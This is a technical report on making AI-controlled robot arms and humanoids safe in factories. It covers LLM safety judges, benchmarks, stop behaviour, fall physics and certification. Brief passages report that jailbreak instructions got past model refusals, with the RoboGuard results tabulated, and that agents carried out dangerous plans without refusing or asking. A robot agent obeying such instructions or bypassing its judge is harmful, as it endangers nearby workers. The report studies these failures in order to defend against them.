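The loosest restriction lets the agent propose any action and has a second model check each one for risk. In *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the second model receives a camera image and a proposed action and explains any risk it finds. The researchers separated it from the planning model because existing agents either missed risky actions or flagged safe ones as risky.

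In Zhu and colleagues' system, also called LEASH, a judge gives a safety score between 0 and 1 at three points: when the instruction arrives, before each action, and before an operation that the robot cannot undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. The software blocks anything that does not score above a threshold. Each approval is a "lease" that covers only the current task, action or operation, so the agent has no standing permission to move the robot.

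A judge of this kind can catch a hazard that nobody wrote down, such as a cup of milk passing over a power strip. It can also miss the same hazards as the agent, since both may have learned from similar data. In LEASH, the agent and the judge use the same written safety policy, so an error in the policy affects both.

The most obvious drawback is delay. When Zhu and colleagues tried a general-purpose model as the judge, each call took about 20 seconds and a task needed at least ten calls. That adds up to more than three minutes per task, while the example cell delivers a casting in under 15 seconds. Zhu and colleagues switched to faster models that return only a score or a choice. False alarms also cause delays. If the judge reviews two actions per casting and wrongly blocks 1% of them, the arm stops unnecessarily about five times an hour.

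### Permissions for the example cell

The example cell does one job, so a short list of skills and a few sensors can cover most of its hazards. The second model is useful mainly for objects that aren't castings but weigh about as much as one.

| Request or object | Permission | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Casting of 3 to 5 kg into an empty slot | Yes | Skill list, scale in the wrist, switch under each slot |
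| Casting on top of another casting | No | Switch under each slot |
| Casting above 40 °C | No, leave it in the bin | Infrared thermometer above the bins |
| Knife, tool or unknown object | No, put it back and call the assembler | Scale, then the second model |
| Passing anything directly to a person | No | No such skill |
| Liquids and chemicals | No | No such skill, and none stored within reach |
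| Starting another machine | No | No such skill, no connection to the machine, the technician's lock |
| New type of casting | Only after a new assessment | Integrator recalculates the contact limits and extends the list |

The agent must not be able to edit this table, for the same reason it must not be able to edit the safety controller's limits.

A robot that does odd jobs around a factory would need a much longer list, and eventually the integrator has to rely on a model's judgement. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, Alexander Robey, one of RoboGuard's developers, argues that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when people could foresee most risks, but that AI-enabled robots need more layers of safeguards. His argument is convincing for the odd-job robot, though simple checks still provide most of the protection in a cell with two skills.

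### How well models judge danger in written tests

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest written test, with 12,279 planning tasks. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table or in a drawer would complete the task, but the child could reach it on the table. The description mentions the child, but the model has to infer the danger. An ordinary program then checks the plan, so the result does not depend on another model's assessment.

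Twenty-three models were tested on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous in just over 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best on safety, but nearly one in five of its working plans was dangerous. About half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working plans were dangerous.

The share of tasks a model plans safely is roughly the share it can plan multiplied by the share in which it avoids the danger, so a model that scores 50% on both plans safely about a quarter of the time. From Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model to its 405-billion-parameter one, the share of tasks planned rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share in which the model avoided the danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The larger model looks much safer mostly because more of its plans work.

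The researchers also found that models did worse when the safe plan needed extra steps, which is a good reason to enforce weighing in code instead of trusting the agent to include it. Real workplaces also offer plenty of irrelevant actions, and when the researchers added such actions to 50 tasks, the share of safe plans fell by 18.6 percentage points on average.

Zhang and colleagues tested the versions of the commercial models available in November 2025, so newer models may do better. The test also counts any danger, however small, as a failure. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of hazards that develop over long plans, grades them by severity, which is closer to how an integrator assesses risk.

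Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks add images and video. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, along with a way of generating written rules for robots from examples of undesirable situations. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which, according to the summary in *ARC* (2026), tests whether models can judge the risk of injury, keep to the limits of a particular robot body, and notice danger developing in a video. The 2025 paper on ASIMOV-2.0 found that models had trouble keeping to those limits, and that smaller models, or models given less computing time, usually did worse. Models fast enough to serve as a judge that approves each action within a second or so are therefore likely to be the less accurate ones.

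In July, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a supervising model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person when it is unsure. In November it added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which contains hundreds of disguised unsafe requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. *ARC* also notes that a permission table is meant to settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site, which a benchmark like ASIMOV-Agentic does not do.

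### What happened in simulators and on real robots

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI, notes that a written test cannot show how one action changes the danger of the next. Zhu and colleagues therefore had six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones. In one task, the user has the robot move a pan that is being heated and later asks it to put the pan in their hands, so the agent has to remember that the pan is hot. The models caused harm in 9 to 77% of runs, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

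With LEASH, the harm rate fell for all six models, and four of them caused no harm on the real arm. If each of the 13 tasks ran once, a model with a true harm rate of up to about 21% could still have caused no harm in the test. Some models handled scenes with people in simulation but became too cautious in similar scenes on the real robot, which would make them of little use beside an assembler.

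Sun and Zhang tested innocent requests that the surroundings made dangerous, such as switching on a socket that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. In simulation, their agents reached an unsafe outcome in 71 to 100% of the 17 tasks, depending on the model and its settings, and never refused or asked for confirmation. With so few tasks, the differences between models mean little. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real arm and report that the unsafe behaviour occurred there too. Two of the five were innocent requests, including one to carry a cup of water along a path that crossed a bare memory module.

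Both groups built every task around a hazard, so their percentages don't measure accident rates in ordinary work. If one casting in a thousand presented such a hazard and the agent mishandled half of those castings, the example cell would have about one unsafe event per eight-hour shift.

Hostile instructions have also got past the refusals built into models, in simulation and on real robots. Ravichandran and colleagues used such instructions as a worst case for RoboGuard:

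| Setting | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 210 trials | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, attacker can inspect RoboGuard | not tested | 5.2% |
| Real wheeled robot, 35 instructions | 100% | 0% |

The robot still completed all ten safe tasks. No failures in 35 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and the 35 instructions were rewordings of only seven requests. The robot had no arm, so the experiments are better evidence about limits on where a robot goes than about limits on what it picks up.

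Press reports of tests by Robocurve, which evaluates AI-controlled robots, suggest that the robots are less safe when their camera images are poor. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots crossed the accepted risk threshold in 27% of trials, and in 88% when the testers blurred the camera images. The report does not describe the test design, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the effect could matter in factories, where lenses get dirty.

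Google DeepMind has the result closest to the example cell. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved metal brackets from bins to trays with 96% success, according to Infobae. At 245 castings an hour, that rate would mean about ten failures an hour, and the figure doesn't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. In the company's own evaluations, a new method of steering around hazards raised the rate of safe task completion near people by 43%. Infobae gives no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 30% to 43% or from 60% to 86%.

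Google DeepMind does not treat its models as protection for people. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* explains that its models are designed to stop when a person enters the work area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An integrator, too, can count a model's judgement only as an extra safeguard, so objects that would be dangerous if the model failed to recognise them do not belong within the arm's reach.

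### When permission ends in the middle of a task

A robot may lose permission to continue while its arm is carrying a casting, because a supervisor cancels the order or the second model rejects the next step. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that a robot can stop halfway through a physical action, and that this can create a new risk. The integrator therefore has to define an exit state, the condition the robot should end up in when it loses permission. Losing permission is different from a fault or a hazard. If someone is in danger, the protective stop takes priority over any exit state.

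The right exit state depends mainly on what the robot is holding:

| Situation | Exit state |
|---|---|
| Gripper empty | Stop and hold position |
| Casting above a bin | Lower it into the bin and release it |
| Casting between bin and tray | Stop, then return it slowly to the bin |
| Casting partly in its slot | Finish placing it, because it could tip if released |
| Hot part above a person (another cell) | Move it clear, then set it down on a heatproof rest |
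| Container being poured (another cell) | Turn it upright and hold it |
| Load that a person is also carrying (another cell) | Hold still until the person confirms a good grip |

A single "stop" command would suit the empty gripper but not the hot part. Opening the gripper would be wrong in most of these situations. The gripper also needs a spring or similar mechanism to keep it closed without power, so that it doesn't drop the casting during a category 0 stop.

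A fixed program should carry out the exit, because the agent has just lost permission to act. In LEASH, by contrast, the agent responds to a refusal by making a new plan from fresh camera images, and the judge reviews that plan too. This gives the agent a chance to finish the job another way, but the robot keeps holding the object in the meantime. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether models choose correctly between recovering on their own and handing over to a person. In the example cell, the fixed program can put the casting down before the assembler decides what happens next.

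To define the exits, the integrator divides each skill into stages and writes down the exit state for each stage, how long it may take and who approved it. Some of this may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, but advises checking what they cover. A state such as "stopped" describes the machine but not what should happen to the part in its gripper.

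Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's response with the approved exit. Random withdrawals can easily miss a short stage, so the integrator should also time some to fall within the short stages. If a casting is partly in its slot for half a second of a 14.7-second cycle, the integrator would need about 87 random withdrawals for a 95% chance of hitting that stage at least once. These trials can be part of the agent's acceptance tests. They should also record how long a withdrawal takes to reach the motors, since a casting moving at 250 mm per second travels another 10 cm during a 0.4-second delay.

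## Stopping a humanoid that falls without power

If every other measure in the example cell fails, the safety controller cuts the power and the brakes hold the arm still. A humanoid has no such last resort, because it falls when the power goes off. It stays upright only because its controller keeps shifting its weight and moving its feet.

An 80 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor has about 700 J of potential energy (80 × 9.81 × 0.9). The example arm, holding a casting, has 40 J of kinetic energy at full speed and 0.63 J at its reduced speed. In the contact model for that arm, a blow to the chest reaches the 280 N limit once the tissue has absorbed about 1.6 J. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor and the robot's own frame, but the force would exceed the limit if a person's chest absorbed even a quarter of one per cent of it.

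A 1.8 m robot that falls stiffly, like a pole, can hit anything within about 1.8 m of its feet, or further if its arms are stretched out. Its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. People nearby would have little time to react, because in the simplest model of balance a lean of 2 degrees grows to about 27 degrees within a second. Some humanoids weigh more than 80 kg. Agility's new Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, and would have about 1,140 J of potential energy if its centre of mass were at the same height.

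### A safe state that needs power

The standards for safety-related control systems assume that a machine is safe once it has no power, a property engineers call fail-passive. A humanoid's safe state is usually standing still, which is an active safe state that lasts only while control and power keep working. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

The stop categories don't fit well either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's halt to category 1, but category 1 ends with the power off, and their robot needs its motors powered to stay standing. That looks more like category 2, which IEC 60204-1 does not permit for an emergency stop. A humanoid could meet category 1 by sitting or kneeling before the power goes off, if it can hold that posture without its motors.

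### The Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues built their cell at Siemens around a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, about 1.3 m tall and roughly 35 kg. It carries one-inch cubes between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 m space. A conveyor blocks most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side. When something interrupts the curtain, a safety PLC (an industrial controller for safety functions) sends a wireless stop signal. Software on the robot's own computer receives the signal and sends the walking controller a halt command.

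The team used this arrangement to find where the established assessment methods stop working. They work for the light curtain, the emergency-stop button and the safety PLC. In the humanoid cell, however, the walking controller replaces the two contactors that cut the power in Siemens's reference example. It runs on a computer that is not safety-rated, and nobody has established how often it fails to bring the robot to a balanced halt. The complete safety function therefore has no PFHD or performance level, however reliable the other parts are.

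The team also worked out how long each stage takes:

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an interruption | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input module passes it on | 4–10 ms | Configured setting |
| Safety PLC completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Wireless signal arrives | 30–39 ms, with a time-out at 192 ms | Measurement; configured time-out |
| Robot's software receives the signal | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
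| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Video measurement |

The longest times add up to 1.12 s, which Ding and colleagues give as a worst case of about 1.1 s. The robot takes nearly nine tenths of that time to stop, so faster sensors would hardly help.

This worst case is too optimistic because it assumes a wireless delay of 39 ms, the longest that is usual. The robot treats the connection as lost only after 192 ms, so a stop signal could take almost that long without triggering the time-out. Using 192 ms instead raises the worst case to about 1.27 s.

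The team then tested connection failures while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its wired connection and stopped the safety PLC, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s and did not topple.

Twelve trials without a fall are encouraging, but they are consistent with a true fall rate of up to about 22%. The slowest trial also took longer than the 1.19 s expected from adding the time-out to the longest measured stop, so 1.0 s may be too short as a worst case for the robot's own stop.

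Ding and colleagues left several other measurements for a follow-up study. These include how the stopping distance changes with walking speed, how often the system stops without cause, how reliably it restarts and how much packet loss the wireless link tolerates. They also planned 20 to 30 trials each for interruptions while the robot was walking, picking and placing, but they report trial results only for lost connections.

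### How far away people must stay

The formula S = KT + C gives the position of the light curtain for each of these times. The figures below assume a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, and a curtain that detects 30 mm objects, which requires an allowance of 0.13 m.

| | Usual wireless delay | Time-out limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total time, T | 1.12 s | 1.27 s |
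| Person's travel, KT | 1.79 m | 2.04 m |
| Intrusion allowance, C | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| Distance if the robot stays in place | 1.92 m | 2.16 m |
| Robot's approach at 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.64 m |
| Distance with the robot approaching | 2.48 m | 2.80 m |

The table assumes the robot moves at full speed until it stops, which slightly overstates how far it travels. Ding and colleagues' own formula leaves a larger margin because it adds a braking distance to that travel.

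Even the shortest distance in the table is longer than the cell's 1.5 m width, so the integrator would have to put the curtain well outside the robot's working area or keep the robot far from the open side.

None of these distances allows for a fall. If the G1 toppled towards the curtain at the end of its stop, it could reach another 1.3 m. For a 1.8 m humanoid that took just as long to stop, the total would be about 4.6 m.

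### Stopping in the middle of a step

How long a humanoid takes to stop depends on where its feet are when the stop signal arrives. It can slow down quickly if both feet are on the floor, because they give it a wide base, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step before it can stand still.

The capture point is the place where the robot has to put its foot to come to rest above it. The simplest model treats the robot as a point mass at a constant height h on a weightless leg. The further the mass is from the point above the foot, the harder gravity pushes it away. A robot moving at speed v therefore comes to rest only if its foot lands at this distance ahead of its centre of mass:

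d = v√(h/g)

With h at 0.9 m, the square root is about 0.30 s, so the capture point is 15 cm ahead at 0.5 m/s, 30 cm ahead at 1 m/s and 61 cm ahead at 2 m/s. A robot whose standing foot extends 15 cm ahead of its centre of mass can barely stop from 0.5 m/s without another step. At 1 m/s it has to take another step, and if the stop command freezes its legs with the other foot in the air, it tips over its toes.

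The same model also gives a limit on how hard the robot can brake. To slow down at a rate a, the robot has to push against the floor at a point ah/g ahead of its centre of mass. At 2.5 m/s², the braking rate of the example arm, that point is 23 cm ahead, beyond the end of the foot. A foot that extends 15 cm ahead allows only about 1.6 m/s², and braking harder makes the robot fall.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the share of states from which a simulated robot could not stop safely rose from 30.5% to 36.8% when they increased the floor's friction. They explain that the feet could no longer slip slightly, so the sudden braking tipped the robot over the edges of its feet.

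The integrator has to calculate the separation distance from the slowest stop, which will normally be one that starts mid-step. Limiting the walking speed near people reduces the distance the robot covers while stopping and makes it less likely to need another step.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A stoppability monitor is a program that continuously estimates whether the robot could still stop safely. If the estimate gets too low, the monitor can trigger a stop while a safe one is still possible.

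Sun and colleagues trained such a monitor for a G1 that picks an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and releases it. They took states from recorded runs, simulated a stop from each one and noted whether the robot reached a stable standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a neural network to predict the result. Collecting more examples where the network had made mistakes reduced the number of simulated stops they needed.

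On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor missed 5.9% of unsafe states and raised false alarms in 30.0% of safe ones. In most of the unsafe states in the simulations, the robot's upper body would hit something while its legs stood still. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the monitor works when a robot raises an arm beside a conveyor than when it falls over.

The simulation results do not support Sun and colleagues' further claim that their monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2. With a stricter threshold, the monitor recognised more than 99% of unsafe states, and a 99% success rate matches the SIL 2 scale for safety functions that act no more than about once a year. But a protective stop in a factory acts far more often, so its SIL depends on dangerous failures per hour.

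At the strictest threshold, the monitor missed 0.62% of unsafe states and rejected 38% of safe ones. If the robot entered one unsafe state an hour, the monitor would miss about 0.006 unsafe states an hour, roughly 6,000 times the limit for SIL 2. Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both studies, and in the study of the G1 cell they write that such a monitor alone does not provide a certifiable argument.

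*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Stop, a system that decides whether a humanoid should try to stop upright. It estimates how likely an upright stop is to succeed and, separately, how close the robot is to falling, based on its height, tilt and speed. It attempts to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five control steps, or a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches the motors to damping, so that they resist movement while the robot sinks to the floor.

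The stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting states taken from recordings of human movement. It did worse at higher speeds, with the limit of recovery somewhere around 2 to 3 m/s. The team tested the choice between stopping and collapsing on 16,161 simulated stops from walking and running:

| | Always try to stop | Let Safe-Stop choose |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops upright | 15,364 | 13,873 |
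| Robot tries to stop and falls | 797 | 31 |
| Robot collapses on purpose | 0 | 2,257 |

Safe-Stop prevented most of the uncontrolled falls, but the robot ended up on the floor almost three times as often. In two thirds of the deliberate collapses, the robot could have stopped upright. The trade-off is worthwhile only if a deliberate collapse is much less dangerous than a fall, which the study did not test. Safe-Stop was also less reliable with unfamiliar movements. On the recordings of human movement, when both estimates had to agree, it wrongly approved 18.5% of the stops that failed.

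In tests on a real G1, the robot failed to stop in 5 of 90 trials with the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 with the hardest. These counts are less certain because the researchers did not record the robot's pose and inferred the falls from Safe-Stop's own estimates. A factory robot that failed equally often on easy movements and stopped ten times a day would fall about once every two days.

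Both systems could make falls rarer, so makers have good reason to use them as extra safeguards. But neither is reliable enough for a person to stand safely within the robot's falling distance.

### Collapsing in a small space

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can fold its legs and sink straight down instead of toppling. It still has to absorb the same 700 J or so, but over one second that averages only 700 W, spread across several joints. Sinking would also endanger people in a much smaller area.

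Neura Robotics, a German maker, says it designed its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, to do this. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, founder David Reger said that if a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot first tries to regain its balance and otherwise collapses onto itself. This is a sensible design goal, but his description is not a test result, so a buyer should ask to see the robot collapse with a failed knee, a heavy load and no main power.

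A robot that needs working motors and software to control its fall depends on parts that may have failed. A designer can reduce that dependence by using motors that resist movement when a circuit connects their windings together, which works without a power supply. The robot would still fall, but more slowly, and a folding knee could still trap a nearby person's hand.

### Wheels and fences

A wide, wheeled base avoids most of the problem. If the robot's centre of mass is well inside the area between its wheels, it stays upright when the power goes off, and the integrator can treat its upper body much like any other robot arm.

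Even a stable wheeled base can tip if it brakes too hard. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m up and 0.3 m behind the front wheels, it starts to tip when it decelerates at about 3.3 m/s². Stretching out an arm with a heavy load moves the centre of mass forward and lowers that limit. The integrator can prevent tipping by limiting the speed and keeping the load close to the body while the base is moving. The main disadvantage of wheels is that they can't climb stairs, but few factory jobs require that.

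A humanoid on legs can work behind a fence. Because the fence keeps people out, its distance from the robot doesn't have to allow for their walking speed. The fence must either withstand the robot's fall or stand further away than the robot can reach. But it takes up space. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, as saying that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with a 10-by-20 set of Plexiglas walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

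A marked exclusion zone with sensors is more flexible, but it takes up even more floor space. At the 4.6 m calculated above, it would extend further in every direction than most enclosures, and people could still walk into it.

A humanoid on legs makes little sense in the example cell, because the assembler would spend her whole shift within its falling distance and an arm bolted to the bench can do the same job.

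### Humanoids in factories in late 2026

Agility Robotics added safety equipment to its robot, Digit, but still needed a fence. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that the third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever communication failed. In the Siemens cell, the same kind of fault brought the robot to a standstill, because it could stop and keep its balance without the connection.

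Agility next put a safety PLC inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. The company says this was still not enough to guarantee people's safety, so every Digit at a customer's site works behind barriers.

Those sites include plants or warehouses of Schaeffler, GXO and Toyota's Canadian subsidiary. Claims Journal reports nine sites and more than 65,000 hours of operation. This is useful experience with walking and lifting, but it provides little evidence about working beside people, who were on the other side of the barrier. Even if Digit had no dangerous failures in that time, this would show only that its dangerous failure rate is probably below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range for PL a.

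Digit 5, announced in September, is meant to work outside the enclosure. Agility aims for "cooperative safety", in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. This is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to power and force limiting. Cameras and AI software detect people, and a separate safety controller triggers the response. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Digit waits or moves aside when someone is at a distance, and can squat into a sitting position when they come very close.

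Sitting down is a good response for a balancing robot, because it lowers the centre of mass and may allow the power to go off safely. But it depends on detecting the person early enough and on the legs working. Customers will get early access in the first half of 2027, according to techAU, so there is no record yet of how well it works in ordinary production.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that Boston Dynamics and 1X, like Agility, are taking large advance orders for humanoids designed to work beside people. He expects such robots to work outside safety cages within 18 months, before the safety standards are ready. Figure has also been working on standards for collaborative humanoids, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

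Reports of factory trials often focus on output, which doesn't show whether people could walk past the robot safely. For example, Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026) describes a robot from the British company Humanoid that worked for more than eight hours in a Siemens factory in Germany, moving about 60 containers an hour and completing over 90% of its tasks.

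A factory considering a robot from Apptronik, Tesla, Unitree or any other maker should ask the same questions: how long the slowest stop takes, what happens if the power or connection fails mid-step, how far the robot can reach when it falls, and whether its existing installations have barriers.

### What outside bodies have assessed

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that its robot Digit passed a field evaluation at one customer's site by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, an independent private laboratory that OSHA recognises as competent. The evaluation covered mechanical hazards, electric shock and interaction with people. Agility calls Digit "regulatory-approved" as a result, which goes too far because OSHA recognises the laboratory but does not approve the robot. Agility also notes that such evaluations apply only to the site where they are done.

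Digit's safety PLC provides functions that meet PL d, according to a company statement on Business Wire. That rating covers the controller but not the robot's ability to stay upright after the controller orders a stop.

Digit 5 has yet to complete most of its certification. Quartz (2026) reports that Agility and Nvidia plan to check the robot's software, AI and cybersecurity in Nvidia's inspection laboratory before Agility seeks final certification from a third party. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, the US accreditation body ANAB has confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality, but this accreditation does not cover the robots it inspects. Nvidia also supplies the computer Digit uses to detect people, so the later third-party assessment will be more credible.

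Agility expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark. Because the robot uses AI to detect people and avoid collisions, Agility may need a notified body to assess those functions under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

A fixed arm is much easier to certify because it doesn't need to balance once it has stopped. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified its fast, fenceless arm, which has sensors that detect nearby objects, to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all safety features at PL d. Humanoids have no finished safety standard of their own. Agility is helping to write one, ISO 25785-1, along with a US technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108. The company's experience is valuable for this work, but it also has a commercial interest in rules that its robots can meet.

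### Incidents and the lawsuit against Figure

The incidents reported so far mostly involve public performances. Besides the robot that kicked a child in China, Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. Agility argues that makers whose robots bump into people in demonstrations have not prioritised safety. Agility competes with those makers, but its criticism is reasonable, since a barrier or more distance would have removed much of the risk.

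Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, has sued the company in a federal court in California. Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him in September 2025 after he warned its chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter-inch (about 6 mm) deep into a steel refrigerator door.

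According to the complaint, Figure had him prepare a safety plan for two prospective investors, then "gutted" it the same month it closed a large funding round. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance, that his allegations are false, and that it will discredit them in court.

These claims are only allegations. The alleged damage to the refrigerator concerns the force of the robot's limbs, which can injure someone even if the robot stays balanced. A factory can investigate that danger without waiting for a verdict by requiring contact-force measurements for any humanoid before letting people work within its reach.

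## Testing the safety functions on the finished cell

So far, the example cell's limits exist only in calculations, data sheets and controller settings. Before the assembler starts work at the bench, the integrator has to test whether the finished cell stays within them.

Part 2 of ISO 10218 requires these tests. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2011 edition had a binding table of properties to check, while the 2025 edition puts the duty in the main text and keeps the table, now Annex H, as guidance. An integrator can therefore choose a different method but cannot skip the check. The duty also applies to cells with a force-limited arm. In a technical report on such tests, RIA (2018), then the US robotics trade association, warns that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box".

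During the tests, nobody stands within the arm's reach. Test pieces and a measuring device take the assembler's place.

### Documents and settings

The integrator starts with the list of safety functions and collects the certificate, failure rate and response time of every component each function depends on. Ding and colleagues label each time value in their humanoid cell as specified, configured or measured. Other integrators could do the same, because the labels show which times nobody has tested.

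Next, the integrator reads every limit back from the safety controller and compares it with the list. Comparing checksums alone is not enough, because the checksum will still match if someone typed 520 mm per second instead of 250 and then approved the settings.

The cell passes if every function's PFHD is in the range for its required performance level, every limit matches the list, and the controller's checksum matches the signed record. The integrator compares the checksum again after the last test because people often change settings while testing.

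### Tripping every safety function

The integrator then triggers each safety function and times the reaction. The timing should come from a separate instrument, because the controller's own log could contain the same error as the function under test. One option is a high-speed camera that films both the arm and a lamp wired to the trigger.

| Safety function | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Push a test cylinder into the outer zone while the arm moves at 2.0 m/s; then command 300 mm/s with the cylinder still there | Braking starts within 150 ms and the arm slows to 250 mm/s; the second command leads to a stop |
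| Protective stop | Push the cylinder into the inner zone | Braking starts within 150 ms; if the arm then creeps, the power goes off |
| Position limit | Drive the arm across each boundary | Braking starts within 100 ms and the arm comes to rest inside the space that the risk assessment assumed |
| Contact force limit | Drive the arm against a force sensor | The arm stops within 50 ms and releases the pressure |
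| Gripper lock | Command the gripper to open outside its permitted space | The gripper stays shut, and the manual release works |
| Emergency stop | Press each button while the arm moves | Braking starts within 100 ms, and the power is off afterwards |
| Restart interlock | Clear the zone, then switch the power off and on, with the agent sending commands throughout | The arm stays still until someone presses reset and gives a start command |

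Testers need to repeat each test about ten times and use the slowest result. They also have to move the cylinder into the scanner's zones at many points along the boundary, including the corners and the places where a trolley might stand.

The position limit is easy to set wrongly because the arm keeps moving after it crosses the limit. At 2.0 m/s, the arm travels 0.20 m during the response time and another 0.80 m while braking, so it stops 1 m beyond the limit. At 250 mm/s, it overshoots by less than 4 cm. The integrator therefore has to set the limit well inside the permitted space or have the safety controller slow the arm near the edge.

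### Stopping time and distance

The scanner zones are based on an assumed braking rate of 2.5 m/s² for the arm. If the robot has no safety function that limits its stopping time or distance, the manufacturer must supply measured stopping data for 27 combinations of speed, load and reach (33, 66 and 100% of each maximum). According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition also requires data for category 2 stops, which the example cell uses most.

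If the robot does have such a function, the integrator sets a maximum stopping time or distance. The function ensures the arm can always stop within that maximum, for instance by limiting its speed more when it is stretched out under a heavy load. The distance calculation then uses the maximum instead of the measured data.

In both cases, the integrator should still measure some stops in the finished cell, because the zones depend on them. The hardest stops are usually with the full 10 kg load and the arm stretched out or moving downwards. The table gives the longest results the calculation allows, and the last column includes the 0.15 s response time.

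| Speed | Braking distance | Braking time | Time from trigger to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (0.66 m/s) | 0.09 m | 0.26 s | 0.41 s |
| 66% (1.32 m/s) | 0.35 m | 0.53 s | 0.68 s |
| 100% (2.0 m/s) | 0.80 m | 0.80 s | 0.95 s |

The cell passes this test if the slowest of ten stops at each speed is within the limit in the table. If it isn't, the integrator recalculates the zones with the measured value or lowers the maximum speed, then tests again.

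### Finding the worst pose and speed

To test a programmed arm, an integrator can run the program, find the points where the arm could hit or trap someone, and place the measuring device there. An arm controlled by an agent doesn't follow a fixed program, so the integrator has to look for the worst pose and speed that the safety controller permits, even if the agent has never used them.

The robot's pose can greatly affect the force of a collision. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove two commercial arms downwards onto a measuring device in different parts of their workspace. The forces varied by more than 100% and tended to be greater near the robot's base and at lower heights. The formulas in ISO/TS 15066 greatly overestimated some forces and underestimated others. In the example cell, these results suggest testing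 the edge of the tray nearest the arm and the bottoms of the bins, even if the agent usually works further out.

Nobody can measure every pose, because an arm with six joints, each tried at only ten angles, has a million of them, and varying the speed, direction and load adds more cases. Simulation can narrow down the poses to measure. Svarny and colleagues trained a model on a limited number of measurements to predict the force from the speed, the height and the distance from the base. An integrator could use a similar model to rank the poses and then measure those with the highest predicted force.

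The person's behaviour matters as well. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, a 2021 paper, takes up the idea of using simulated people to look for hazards. A search of this kind could work as follows in the example cell:

1. The simulated worker has a set of actions, such as stepping, leaning and reaching. The simulated arm may make any movement within the safety envelope.
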